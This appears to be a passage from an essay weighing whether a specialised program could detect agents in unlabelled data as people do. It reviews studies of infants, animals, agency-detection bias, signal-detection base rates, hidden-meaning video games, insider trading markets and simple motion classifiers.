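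Some support comes from an experiment in which fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most copied her if her hands were free, but only a minority did if her hands were holding a blanket around her. They apparently concluded that she had used her forehead because of the blanket, which did not affect them.

*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) describes a large replication, across several laboratories, of a study that recorded where 11-month-olds look before a hand arrives. The original study reported that infants look towards the toy the hand had grasped before, even after the toy has moved. In the replication, they looked along the hand's old path. This limits what Woodward's result implies but doesn't overturn it, because she measured a reaction after the event. Dennett's standard is successful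 prediction, and on this evidence infants can recognise that an action doesn't fit a goal before they can use the goal to predict the action.

Csibra's scheme is encouraging for premise 3 because it contains nothing about human bodies or lives. It works on balls, and a programmer could write the efficiency check. Csibra also argues that infants can apply the scheme without extensive experience of human behaviour. They do not seem to need practice at the action they are watching either. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo and colleagues, 2023) reports that infants infer the goals of reaching before they have any experience of reaching themselves. But these infants have had months to watch people and objects, and no experiment can rule out the influence of what they learned in that time the way the dark incubator does for chicks.

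The cues that attract newborns are also a poor guide to which objects older infants treat as having goals. Csibra reports that infants attribute goals more readily to objects that visibly move by themselves, but also attribute them without seeing what started the motion. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several studies in which self-started motion was neither sufficient nor necessary. A program that copied the newborn's biases would therefore not reproduce what a one-year-old can do.

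### Dogs and jumping spiders

Dogs have plenty of experience but no language and much less general knowledge than people. In *Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* (Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi, 2017), 24 dogs watched two remote-controlled cars chase each other around a room, and two cars drive about independently. They watched both displays for the same length of time. The researchers then presented one car from each display, with a ball attached, and the dogs approached the car from the chase sooner. However, the cars' bodies differed in colour and shape between the two displays, and each body always appeared in the same kind of display, so a preference for the bodies used in the chase could also explain the result.

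When Abdai and colleagues showed dogs a chase and independent motion side by side on a screen, the dogs soon turned to the independent motion. Adult humans and five-month-old infants do the same. One explanation is that they recognise the chase quickly and then look at what they haven't yet understood. In the review *Perception of animate motion in dogs*, Abdai (2025) accepts that dogs can tell the displays apart but says it is unclear whether they recognise chasing or react to something else, such as how predictable the movement is.

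Jumping spiders also turn towards the less lifelike display. In *Perception of biological motion by jumping spiders*, De Agrò, Rößler and colleagues (2021) held 60 spiders in place above a floating ball, which turned under their legs whenever they tried to face something. Two clouds of dots then approached from opposite sides of a screen. When one cloud moved like the joints of a walking spider and the other moved randomly, the spiders turned more towards the random one. They also preferred random dots to a scrambled version of the walking spider, in which each dot kept its natural path but started in the wrong place. They showed no preference between the scrambled and intact versions, so they seem to respond to how the dots move rather than to the shape of a body.

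Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) gives estimates only in the tens of thousands even for much larger spiders, compared with about 85 billion for a human. The spider estimates may be too low, since *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports a count of about 199,000 in a fruit fly. Even a spider with that many would have less than 1/400,000 of the human number.

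The spider may not even use all of those. In *Eye-specific detection and a multi-eye integration model of biological motion perception*, De Agrò, Rößler and Shamble (2024) painted over some of the eyes of 179 spiders. Spiders that could use only their front side eyes, the pair beside the main front eyes, still distinguished lifelike dots from random ones, but now turned towards the lifelike ones. Those with only the rear side eyes showed no preference. To explain the reversal, the researchers propose a three-layer circuit. In this model, the rear side eyes register anything that moves, while the front side eyes register only dots that move coherently. A random cloud therefore seems to vanish as it passes from the rear eyes' field of view to the front eyes', and the mismatch makes the spider turn to look.

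The proposal did not fully match De Agrò and colleagues' own data. Spiders with both kinds of side eyes uncovered should have preferred the random dots, but they showed no preference. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that the new screen layout or the covered main eyes might explain this. The circuit also includes cells that recognise coherent motion without explaining how they do it, which is the hardest step. It is therefore stronger evidence that the turning behaviour is simple than that the recognition is simple.

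### A cheap detector and a long search

Animals with tiny brains can tell lifelike movement from other movement, and chicks can do it without having seen anything before. Detecting such cues therefore takes little computation and no general knowledge, which supports premises 2 and 3 for this part of the ability. Detection also requires no concept of an agent. *Seeing life in the teeming world* (De Agrò, Galpayage Dona and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews similar "life detectors" in insects and spiders and notes that they can work without the animal understanding that what it detects is alive. A praying mantis, for example, strikes at an artificial caterpillar that lifts its head, but strikes less often if the head and back rise together.

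Zarncke's program has a much harder task than responding to a cue. The spider's eye keeps neighbouring points in the world next to each other in the image, and the proposed circuit depends on this because it compares each patch of the visual field with the patch next to it. A table of unlabelled columns has no such order, so the program must work out which columns are neighbours, information that the spider's wiring already contains.

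Evolution produced that wiring through natural selection, which Cross and colleagues describe as a process of trial and error over evolutionary time. An enormous number of animals lived and died in that process, and the circuit's neuron count doesn't reflect how much trial and error it took. A small program could likewise take a great deal of searching to find.

Evolution's search for a way to detect agents may have been easier than its length suggests. De Agrò and colleagues think that spiders and vertebrates probably evolved the detection of biological motion independently, which would mean that natural selection produced a solution at least twice. Engineers can also study and copy the result without repeating the whole process. But natural selection had a kind of ground truth, because animals that overlooked a predator were more likely to be eaten and those that pounced on blowing leaves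 went hungry. It also tuned the detectors to jointed bodies and to things that move under their own power. The software systems that worry Zarncke provide neither cue, so a detector for them would need other cues, and engineers would have to find those without the feedback that natural selection had.

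## False alarms and missed agents

Mistaking a bear for a boulder can kill an animal, but the opposite mistake only wastes some energy running away. If our ancestors faced such situations often enough, natural selection may have left people with a tendency to see agents that aren't there. Someone who reports an agent at every rustle will never miss one, but their reports don't help distinguish agents from anything else. Such a tendency would therefore weaken premise 1, which says that people identify agents reliably.

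### Better safe than sorry

Guthrie (1993), in *Faces in the Clouds*, used this reasoning to explain religion. He argued that people first interpret ambiguous sights and sounds as humanlike, because a wrong guess does little harm compared with the large benefit of a right one. He counted gods and spirits among the results. The psychologist Justin Barrett (not the Barrett who studied arrowheads in Berlin) proposed a specialised mental mechanism in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000). Researchers now call it the hypersensitive, or hyperactive, agency detection device (HADD).

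*Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019) explains that the two accounts make different predictions. Guthrie expects the bias to operate about equally at all times. Barrett (2004) expects it to increase when people are hunting or think something is hunting them. Barrett also came to claim less about religion than Guthrie does. He thinks false alarms strengthen and spread a culture's existing beliefs in spirits.

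The argument from unequal costs can be made exact. Suppose someone hears a rustle and thinks that an animal caused it with probability p. Running away costs C_false if nothing is there, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Staying put costs C_miss if an animal is there, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Running is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as a needless escape, the threshold for running is a 1/101 probability that a predator is present, or about 1%. Running is therefore worthwhile even when the odds are almost 100 to 1 against a predator.

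This rule is about how to act, so someone can follow it without misperceiving anything. A walker who thinks there is a 2% chance of a bear can back away while believing that the shape is probably a boulder. The HADD hypothesis is the stronger claim that perception or judgement itself is biased. The walker would then tend to see a bear even in a laboratory, where mistakes have no consequences.

### Bias and poor discrimination

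A person can raise many false alarms for two reasons. They may need very little evidence before they say "agent", or they may be bad at telling agents from other things. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two by using the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F together:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the observer says "agent" equally often whether or not one is there. The observer leans towards "agent" when c is negative and towards "no agent" when it is positive. Three invented observers show why both d′ and c matter.

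| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good discrimination, no bias | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 |
| Equally good discrimination, low threshold | 94% | 30% | 2.07 | −0.50 |
| Poor discrimination, no bias | 69% | 31% | 1.00 | 0 |

The last two observers raise almost the same number of false alarms, but only the low-threshold observer behaves as the HADD hypothesis predicts. Its lower threshold also lets it catch more of the real agents.

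### Believers, sceptics and frightened volunteers

If false alarms encourage belief in spirits, believers should have more of them. Van Elk (2013), in *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics*, asked people whether a cloud of moving dots contained a walking human figure. Believers in the paranormal were worse than sceptics at telling the difference, because they said "yes" more often when no figure was there. The gap was a fairly large 0.77 standard deviations. But, as Andersen notes, it disappeared when the display was very noisy, which is when a device that reacts to ambiguity should have the most effect.

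Believers may simply say "yes" more readily to any question. A later experiment at a paranormal fair, reported in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, avoided this problem by asking visitors whether a blurred picture showed a face or a house. Believers did not favour faces, and the only biased group was the sceptics, who favoured houses. A systematic review, *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, found inconsistent results across seven studies of judgements about very noisy images.

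The evidence didn't support the prediction about fear either. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments with 233 people. In four of them, participants looked for a walker made of 12 dots among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. Half the displays contained the walker, and the other half contained the same 12 dots scattered. The researchers tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns or with horror music. In another experiment, participants explored a dark virtual basement or a virtual desert while listening for voices in white noise.

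None of the threats made people significantly more inclined to report an agent. In all five of these experiments, participants leaned towards saying that no agent was there. They still raised false alarms on 26.1% of the trials without an agent, but this was because the task was difficult, not because they had a low threshold for reporting one.

The sixth experiment, with moving geometrical shapes, was the exception. Participants saw intention in 96% of the clips designed to show it and in only 10% of those where shapes bounced around like billiard balls. But they also saw it in 55% of the clips where the shapes moved almost at random. The animators had stopped these shapes from touching each other, and viewers may have taken this for deliberate avoidance. Whatever the reason, the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which non-agents the experimenter chose, so no single figure describes how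 often people see agents that aren't there.

Across the four experiments with the fullest questionnaires (130 people), neither religious nor paranormal belief predicted a bias towards reporting agents. People who considered the world dangerous were slightly biased in that direction. Few participants held strong supernatural beliefs, so this was a weak test of the link with religion. Maij and colleagues also concede that their threats had little to do with the task, since playing horror music doesn't make a cloud of dots dangerous.

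Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, corrected this by making the supposed agents the threat. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and pressed a button whenever they detected a "being". The researchers told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but the forest contained none. Of the 199 people in the final sample, 65% pressed the button at least once. Many had heard footsteps or cracking branches, and some realised they were hearing their own virtual feet.

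The group expecting hostile beings pressed 4.9 times on average and the other group 3.1 times. The averages are unstable because one participant pressed 61 times, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). A further test did not rule out an effect large enough to matter. More anxious people pressed more often, but this doesn't show which caused which. Overall, fear may increase false alarms a little.

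Religious and supernatural beliefs again made no difference, but the sample included few believers. In a separate virtual-reality experiment that PsyPost described in *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly think they're in the presence of another being* (2020), false detections were related to belief in feng shui but not to belief in ghosts and similar agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, conclude that the HADD theory has attracted strong criticism and no supporting evidence, and they propose a theory based on motivation instead. Their conclusion slightly understates the evidence, given van Elk's first result, but nobody has shown that people have a generally low threshold for detecting agents.

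### Expectation

Andersen proposes that people have no special device for over-detecting agents. He applies predictive coding (also called predictive processing), a general theory in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory input. The brain judges each guess by how well it explains the input and how likely it was beforehand. When the input is poor, all the guesses explain it about equally well, so the brain relies on its prior expectations. Someone whose shoe bumps into something in the dark will probably perceive a snake if they are in a snake pit and a stone if they are in a quarry.

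The two theories differ over false alarms about things that aren't agents. Andersen expects people looking for tumbleweed in a sandstorm to report tumbleweed that isn't there. A device that detects only agents wouldn't explain this mistake.

*Agency detection in predictive minds* (Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in another virtual forest that varied both expectation and visibility. People who thought they were likely to meet a being made many more false detections than people who thought it unlikely. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less. Andersen and colleagues suggest that religious teaching may lead people to experience spirits by giving them expectations of where spirits will be, which reverses the cause and effect that Guthrie and Barrett proposed.

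A forest with no agents in it can reveal only false alarms, so Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, used a task in which people could also miss an agent. They told 74 people that either 75% or 25% of the dot displays would contain a human walker, when the true figure was 50% for everyone. Those expecting more walkers said "yes" more readily, and the gap between the groups was about twice as large in the noisiest displays as in the clearest. Noise itself made people in both groups more inclined to say "no", whereas a device tuned to "better safe than sorry" should lean towards "yes" as noise increases.

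Some participants may have seen nothing useful in the noisiest displays and guessed according to the percentage they had heard. The experiment can't distinguish such guessing from a change in what they saw. Participants are less likely to have been trying to please the researchers, since the instruction had no measurable effect on the 26 people who guessed the study's purpose early on.

This is fairly favourable to premise 1, because people who adjust to what is likely are behaving sensibly, and their errors come largely from bad information. It is less favourable to premise 3, that the ability is separable from general knowledge. Chicks and spiders may respond to lifelike movement without such knowledge, but a person in the fog relies on knowing what lives in forests. A program reading columns without headings has no background information about how common agents are where the data came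 from, so its author has to supply the prior probability of an agent, or the program has to estimate it from the data.

### When agents are rare

In most of these experiments, an agent was present about half the time. Agents are much rarer among the candidates in a large table. Suppose a program with 85% hits and 15% false alarms examines 1,000 candidate groups of columns, one of which is an agent. These rates are illustrative, but they would be respectable for a person in the laboratory.

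Suppose a program detects 85% of agents and wrongly reports 15% of non-agents. If only one of 1,000 candidates is an agent, it will report on average 0.85 real agents and 999 × 0.15 ≈ 150 false ones, so only 0.85 / (0.85 + 149.85), or about 0.6%, of its reports will be right. If half the candidates were agents, 85% of the same program's reports would be right. Success in an experiment with many agents is therefore poor evidence that a program will be useful where agents are rare.

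Zarncke could reply that he prefers false alarms to misses, but that would justify acting on the reports only if a miss were more than about 176 times as bad as a false alarm. With the earlier ratio of 100, the cost rule put the threshold for acting at about 1%. A report has only a 0.6% chance of being right, so at that ratio ignoring every report would do less harm than acting on them. A ratio above 176 might be reasonable if the agent is dangerous and an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes, but not if each report leads a regulator to shut something down.

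The program could also require more evidence before it reports anything. If it keeps the same discrimination (d′ = 2.07) but raises its threshold until false alarms fall to 0.1%, its hit rate drops from 85% to about 15%. To keep an 85% hit rate at that false-alarm rate, it would need a d′ of about 4.1, twice its current value, and changing the threshold doesn't raise d′.

People get around the problem by checking. Some participants in Szymanek and colleagues' forest study regretted pressing the button once they saw that the figure in the mist was a tree or a stone. A program can also retest the candidates it first reports. If every test had the same error rates and the errors were independent, a candidate that passed four tests in a row would have a 51% chance of being an agent. But a real agent would pass all four only 52% of the time, and errors in tests on the same recording are unlikely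 to be independent.

One agent per 1,000 candidates is also optimistic. A table of 20 columns has about a million possible groups of columns, and a program that tested them all with a 15% false-alarm rate would report about 157,000 agents that don't exist. People rarely face such odds, because they perceive the world as already divided into a modest number of objects.

### Agents that people overlook

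Zarncke worries more about misses than false alarms, especially misses of agents with no clear physical boundary. These may be harder to detect than the wolves that observers overlooked in the laboratory, each of which was a single disc that moved while someone watched.

Some possible agents act too slowly for people to notice. Maij and colleagues showed each dot display for two seconds, and few experiments on moving shapes last more than a minute or two. A climbing plant that sweeps its tip around until it meets a support looks inert to a passer-by, but in a sped-up film it seems to be searching. Whether or not a plant counts as an agent, people can fail to consider the question simply because it moves slowly. A program can easily avoid this problem because it can read rows recorded a second apart or a year apart in the same way.

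Distributed and collective agents are harder to identify because no single thing moves. People speak of what a company wants, but they probably learned this from law and everyday language rather than from watching its employees. Less familiar collectives have no such convention. *A Phylogeny of Agents* observes that a financial market can look like collective intelligence or algorithmic chaos, depending on the observer's viewpoint.

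People may make both kinds of error at once when they use large language models. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* uses the over-detection hypothesis to help explain why people treat these models as human. A user might therefore mistake the model for a person and overlook the larger system it is part of.

Researchers can calculate how often people miss agents only when they know that an agent was there, and in practice they know because they put it there. For collectives, there is no agreed way of knowing. Hallgren (2025) writes in *Open Questions In Collective Agency* that no foundational theory predicts when a group of components becomes a unified agent with its own goals. The good hit rates in the literature therefore apply only to the kinds of agent that experimenters thought to include. If Andersen is right about expectation, there is reason to suspect that people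 do worse with other kinds, since they would tend to overlook agents where they don't expect any.

### Copying the method without the errors

An algorithm trained on people's judgements would reproduce their mistakes. It would label darts that merely point at a disc as a hunting pack, and it would miss a pursuer waiting in ambush.

One reply is that a program can reuse the human method with a different threshold. It would weigh the evidence as people do, then decide what to report based on how harmful each kind of error is and how rare agents are. Signal detection theory supports this because it treats discrimination and bias as separate quantities, so a programmer can change one without changing the other. Brief instructions shifted people's thresholds in the 2026 walker experiment, and in a program the threshold is a single number.

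The reply works for errors caused by a badly placed threshold, but not where people can't discriminate at all. Observers were guessing about the most indirect wolves, which corresponds to a d′ of zero. A program using the same method could lower its threshold until it reported 90% of such wolves, but it would then also report a wolf in 90% of the displays without one. For a collective agent, the human method may not even include the right group of parts among its candidates, and changing the threshold wouldn't add it.

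To catch these agents, a program would have to use evidence that people don't use, such as an indirect wolf's slight drift towards the sheep. There is no obvious reason why it couldn't. But since people miss these agents, evidence that such a program can be built has to come from work on programs rather than from human ability.

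## Finding agents in games, markets and online accounts

The experiments with wolves, darts and dot walkers all showed people pictures, but Zarncke's argument is about a table of numbers. A direct test of premise 4, that the program's data resemble the data on which people succeed, would be to show people the table without its headings and ask them which columns belong to the same creature. Someone would first have to work out what the unlabelled values stand for, which Zarncke writes "might not be feasible" before moving on to a problem he considers bigger.

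The most useful evidence for the argument would therefore come from studies of people searching raw or scrambled variables. Studies of video games and experimental stock markets are a partial substitute, because these settings lack some of the help that a natural scene gives.

### A video game with its meaning hidden

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on recognising what they see. The researchers built a platform game in which the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster, but they didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or the shortest route, and a new group of 120 people played each version.

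| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures (a monster drawn as a coin) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looked solid, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
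| Plain objects sat among many dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues were missing together | about 20 | about 40 |

In the last version, people took about 20 minutes, 11 times as long as in the original, and wandered almost at random. So many dropped out that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it. The players who stayed were presumably more determined, so 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

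To check whether the redrawn screens were simply harder for anyone to process, Dubey and colleagues trained a learning algorithm on similar versions of a smaller game. Its performance didn't change significantly when they hid what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid. It needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network had a built-in tendency to treat similar patches of the image the same way. The masking therefore hurt people's performance mostly because they could no longer use their knowledge.

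The algorithm was much slower than people. In a simpler pair of games, it needed about 4 million actions however the researchers drew the screen, while people needed about 3,000 with familiar pictures and 6,500 without. Redrawing the game confused people but didn't remove any information the algorithm needed. So if people failed to find agents in a table, a program might still find them.

The experiment is also relevant to premise 3, that the ability is separable from the rest of human knowledge. Players' performance fell more when the objects were hidden among dummies than when their identities were hidden. Dubey and colleagues conclude that very general assumptions, such as that a visibly distinct thing is worth investigating, matter more than knowing that keys open doors. They note that infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, long before they can quickly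 recognise individual objects. A programmer could write down a few general assumptions far more easily than a lifetime of facts. But the assumption about objects doesn't help with a table until someone has grouped the columns.

Winning a platform game is a different task from detecting an agent. Players also had to find a route and time their jumps, and nobody asked them which block was the monster. But even the version with all the visual clues removed kept neighbouring points next to each other on the screen, and its objects still fell downwards. A table with shuffled columns would lack both kinds of help.

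Prior knowledge can also stop people from exploring. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot shared the screen with a princess, and the empty space contained hidden rewards. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An analyst who is sure what an agent looks like could make the same mistake with data, which is why Zarncke avoids using labels.

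### Finding yourself on the screen

Finding agents in a game can include finding the one you control. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2023), 124 people played simple video games in which they had to work out which of several figures they controlled in order to play well. They were nearly optimal at this, while well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error and can master much more complex games, were far from optimal.

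Unlike someone watching a film of a chase, a player can press a key and see what happens. A simple calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that there are eight figures, one of which obeys the player while each of the others moves in one of four directions at random. A figure that ignores the player will match a key press by chance a quarter of the time. After k presses, the expected number of wrong figures that have matched every press is

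7 × (1/4)^k,

which is 1.75 after one press, 0.44 after two and 0.11 after three. With 1,000 figures, seven presses would reduce the expected number to 0.06. The number of presses grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, provided that the player can keep track of all the figures at once.

A recording that included the key presses would often be enough to identify the player's figure, but not always. If the player's figure and a computer-controlled one both dodge falling rocks by going left at the same moments, the key presses match the movements of both. A player who is unsure can press left when there is no rock, and only one figure will respond. This is an intervention, and the formal tests for agents that DeepMind (2022) described rely on experiments for a similar reason.

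The learning algorithms could act, but that wasn't enough because they lacked an efficient way of using their actions to find themselves. They were general learners, however, and a short program written only to eliminate figures that don't follow its commands would solve the eight-figure example easily. Zarncke is right, at least for this narrow task, that a specialised program can be much simpler than a general intelligence.

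The task is easier than his in other ways, because players know that one of the figures is theirs and each figure is already a separate object. Finding somebody else's agent also takes a subtler test than finding one's own. The investigator has to find out whether a thing's response to prodding serves some purpose, since even a ball moves away when prodded. One way is to block its escape route and see whether it takes another.

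### Traders with inside information

In a stock market the agents are people, and an onlooker may see only their orders. In *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010) proposed that people interpret such data using theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. Of the evidence on humans, this comes closest to showing detection of agents in numbers.

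The data came from an experimental market in which students traded a stock for real money. The stock paid a random dividend of 1 to 50 cents, so it was worth about 25 cents to anyone who knew nothing more. In 11 of the 13 sessions, between 2 and 16 of the traders were insiders, who had received an estimate within 10 cents of the true dividend. An insider with an estimate of 40 cents knew that the dividend was at least 30, so buying at 25 guaranteed a profit. Such buying tends to raise the price, and an alert outsider can take the rise as a sign of a high dividend. Trading was anonymous, so nobody could see which orders came from the same person.

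The researchers replayed the sessions to 18 people in a brain scanner. Part of the paracingulate cortex, a region that is often active when people think about other minds, responded more strongly to price movements away from 25 cents when there were insiders. But this doesn't show that the observers detected the insiders. According to the *Internet Appendix for 'Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"'* (2010), the researchers told the observers before each session whether it contained insiders. That announcement could have caused the difference, and only two sessions without insiders were available for comparison. A later review, *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks* (Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty, 2018), also warns that the region is active when people track hidden causes that aren't minds.

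A separate group watched replays of the market that stopped every ten seconds and predicted whether the price of the next trades would be higher, lower or the same, earning $1 per correct answer. They also took two tests of theory of mind. In one they chose the word that best described the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes. In the other they watched a film like Heider and Simmel's and predicted whether the big triangle would move closer to the small one. Bossaerts and colleagues report that success in the market task correlated with scores on the triangle test (0.35) and the eye test (0.30), but not with scores on a test of mathematics and logic.

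The group had only 43 members (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2021, *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*). A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.59 for the first correlation and 0.00 to 0.55 for the second, so the link could be strong or almost absent. Even at face value, the correlations account for only 12% and 9% of the differences between people (the squares of 0.35 and 0.30).

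A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear whether the task measured the ability to identify agents. Participants knew from the instructions that some traders were insiders, and they predicted prices without having to say who was informed or whether anyone was. They also saw the market as a set of circles, one for each price level, blue for offers to buy and red for offers to sell, which grew, shrank and moved as orders arrived. People who are good at predicting where a triangle will go might do well with moving circles for reasons unrelated to reading minds. The eye test contains no movement, so its correlation would be harder to explain this way, but that correlation is also the weaker of the two.

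### A larger test, and markets without insiders

Corgnet and colleagues repeated the work with 125 people, who each watched 60 markets and had to forecast an asset's true value (50, 240 or 490) instead of where its price would go next. Errors were about 2.5 units smaller for each standard deviation increase in triangle test score, a small effect given that errors were about 138 units larger in markets where prices were far from the true value. The eye test didn't predict success in the way the triangle test did, and scores on the two tests were not significantly related, so it is doubtful that both measure a single ability to read minds.

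One question in this study comes close to agent detection. After every five markets, participants divided 100% among three possibilities: that all 12 traders had had partial information, that six had known the true value, or that two had known it. Guessing would put 33% on the right answer. In Corgnet and colleagues' regression, the estimate for a woman with average test scores who saw the simplest price chart is about 36%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. A moving chart with a full list of current offers added between five and six percentage points, and each additional standard deviation on the triangle test added two. These participants had traded in such markets themselves, and they learned the right answer after every forecast. They could apparently extract a little information about who knew what, but far short of the reliable identification that premise 1 requires.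 All three possibilities also included informed traders, so the question didn't test whether participants could tell if any were present.

When prices were misleading, people who scored higher on the triangle test made worse forecasts if they saw the most detailed display, though the evidence for this reversal is weaker (p = 0.064). Bossaerts and colleagues describe a similar problem in markets with bubbles, where the price rises well above the value of the asset. The experimenters had told observers that nobody had inside information, but activity in the brain region associated with theory of mind still increased during bubbles, especially in people who did well on the eye test. This activity followed irregularities in the timing of orders. In a Medical Xpress (2013) article, Bossaerts calls this a "group illusion", in which people see an inconsistent flow of orders and conclude that somebody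 knows better.

A program could easily measure irregular timing, but it would raise the same false alarms. The 2010 paper identifies another numerical cue that may help investors read markets with insiders, which is that the size of price changes persists, so big changes tend to follow big ones. *What Makes a Good Trader?* (Corgnet et al., 2018) concludes from simulations and experiments that theory of mind helps traders judge the quality of market signals, but that they benefit only if they can also process those signals. This counts against premise 3 for markets, since part of human performance seems to come from general reasoning about signals.

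It is also unclear which agent the observers were responding to. Bossaerts and colleagues think that people treat the market as a being with beliefs and desires. They consider this a useful fiction at best, because prices result from many traders interacting, and a group's choices can't generally be described as those of one individual. A program that reported one large agent in these data, instead of several insiders, would contradict the experimenters' records but might still meet Dennett's standard of successful prediction.

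### People and programs online

Deciding whether a person or a program runs an online account differs from finding an agent in complex data, because the judge already knows that an actor is present and which messages are relevant. People's accuracy at this task measures how well they classify a known actor, and is only weak evidence of whether they could find an unknown one.

Telling humans from machines is also different from telling agents from non-agents. A program that pursues a task and changes its approach when its actions stop working may well be an agent, as a person is, while a script that posts the temperature every hour is not. A judge who could recognise machine-written prose perfectly might still be unable to tell these two programs apart.

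Some players can't be classified cleanly as either human or program. Bossaerts and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched and predicted another player's gambles. The researchers told them that the player was a real person, but it was a program imitating choices that people had made earlier. The gambles came from human decisions even though no human was playing.

Accounts are more relevant to Zarncke's problem when nobody knows which actors are behind which accounts. One operator may run a hundred accounts, and ten employees may share one. An investigator then has to decide which accounts act together, much as a program has to decide which columns belong to one creature. Experimenters could give people a similar task by asking them to sort anonymous stock market orders by trader, then checking their answers against the market's records of who placed each order.

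### Picture, knowledge and action

Researchers could present one simulated chase in eight ways to test how much a visual display, labels and the ability to intervene each help people identify agents. Participants would see either moving dots or columns of numbers, with or without labels, and could either push the objects or only study a recording. A chase and its mirror-image version would make a good pair of recordings, because a measure of shared information has the same value for both.

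The picture probably helps most with finding the boundary, since it already shows separate objects. Corgnet and colleagues' participants gained a few percentage points from a richer chart, but even their simplest display was a graph with a known meaning. The gain from seeing a graph instead of bare columns of data could be much larger.

Prior knowledge helps most with recognising what things are for. When Dubey and colleagues replaced a game's key and door with plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first, whereas nearly everyone did in the original. The blocks were still easy to see, so the players had lost clues to the goal but could still make out the objects' boundaries.

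Acting helps people separate cause from coincidence, but they have to understand the results of their actions. Dubey and colleagues made a version of their game that hid all the visual clues, reversed gravity and randomly changed what each key did. They had played an earlier version hundreds of times and could press keys as freely as before, but they still found this one extremely hard to finish.

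Of the eight conditions, unlabelled numbers in a recording are the closest to what Zarncke's program receives. If people could find agents in those numbers, that would directly support premise 4. If they couldn't, a program might still succeed, because it can compare every column with every other without needing a picture, but the human example would no longer be a reason to expect it to.

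## Programs that infer an agent from movement and goals

Premise 3 is that someone could write the human ability to detect agents as a specialised program. Researchers have already done this for parts of the ability. Some programs sort movements by intention or detect a chase, while others work out where a dot is going or test whether a goal explains its path. None of them needs general knowledge of people, animals or everyday life. But their designers give each program part of the answer, such as which circle to watch, or a map and a list of possible goals. The less of this help the programs need, the more strongly they support premise 3.

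### Eliminating intentions one cue at a time

The simplest program uses only the movements of two objects. Berretty, Todd and Blythe (1997), in *Categorization by Elimination*, tested it on 300 recordings of two animated bugs that people had steered around a screen. Each recording showed one of six intentions: pursuit, evasion, fighting, courting, being courted or playing.

The program receives seven measurements of each recording. Barrett and colleagues, whose arrowhead experiments grew out of this work, list them as the objects' average speed, how sharply they turn, the distance between them, the differences in their speed, turning and heading, and the angle between one object's heading and the other's position.

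To set up the program, the designers divide the range of each cue into bins and note which intentions usually fall into each bin. They also rank the cues by how often each one alone gives the right answer. The program then classifies a recording by elimination:

1. It checks the highest-ranked cue and keeps the intentions that belong in that bin.
2. It checks the next cue and keeps only the intentions that fit both. If none fits both, it ignores the new cue.
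3. It continues until one intention is left. If it runs out of cues first, it picks at random from the intentions that remain.

Barrett and colleagues' measurements show how this can work quickly. Following was much slower than any other interaction in their clips, so speed alone identifies it. Chasing and fighting were both fast, but the angle between the two participants' headings separates them. It averaged about 21 degrees for a chaser and its target and about 88 degrees for fighters.

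Berretty and colleagues compared elimination with three methods that always use all seven cues.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the 300 recordings used to set it up | Correct on new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 3.8 on average | 65% | about 56% |
| Counting how many cues favour each intention | 7 | 63% | about 56% |
| The same count, with some cues weighted more | 7 | 64% | about 56% |
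| Neural network | 7 | 88% | 68% |

People scored 49% on the 300 recordings, where guessing would score about 17%. The fairest comparison is with the programs' scores on new recordings, because the people had not seen the recordings before either. On new recordings, elimination used about half the available information and did slightly better than people. The programs still had an advantage, because they had learned from 300 labelled examples of the same game, while people relied on what they already knew about chasing and courting.

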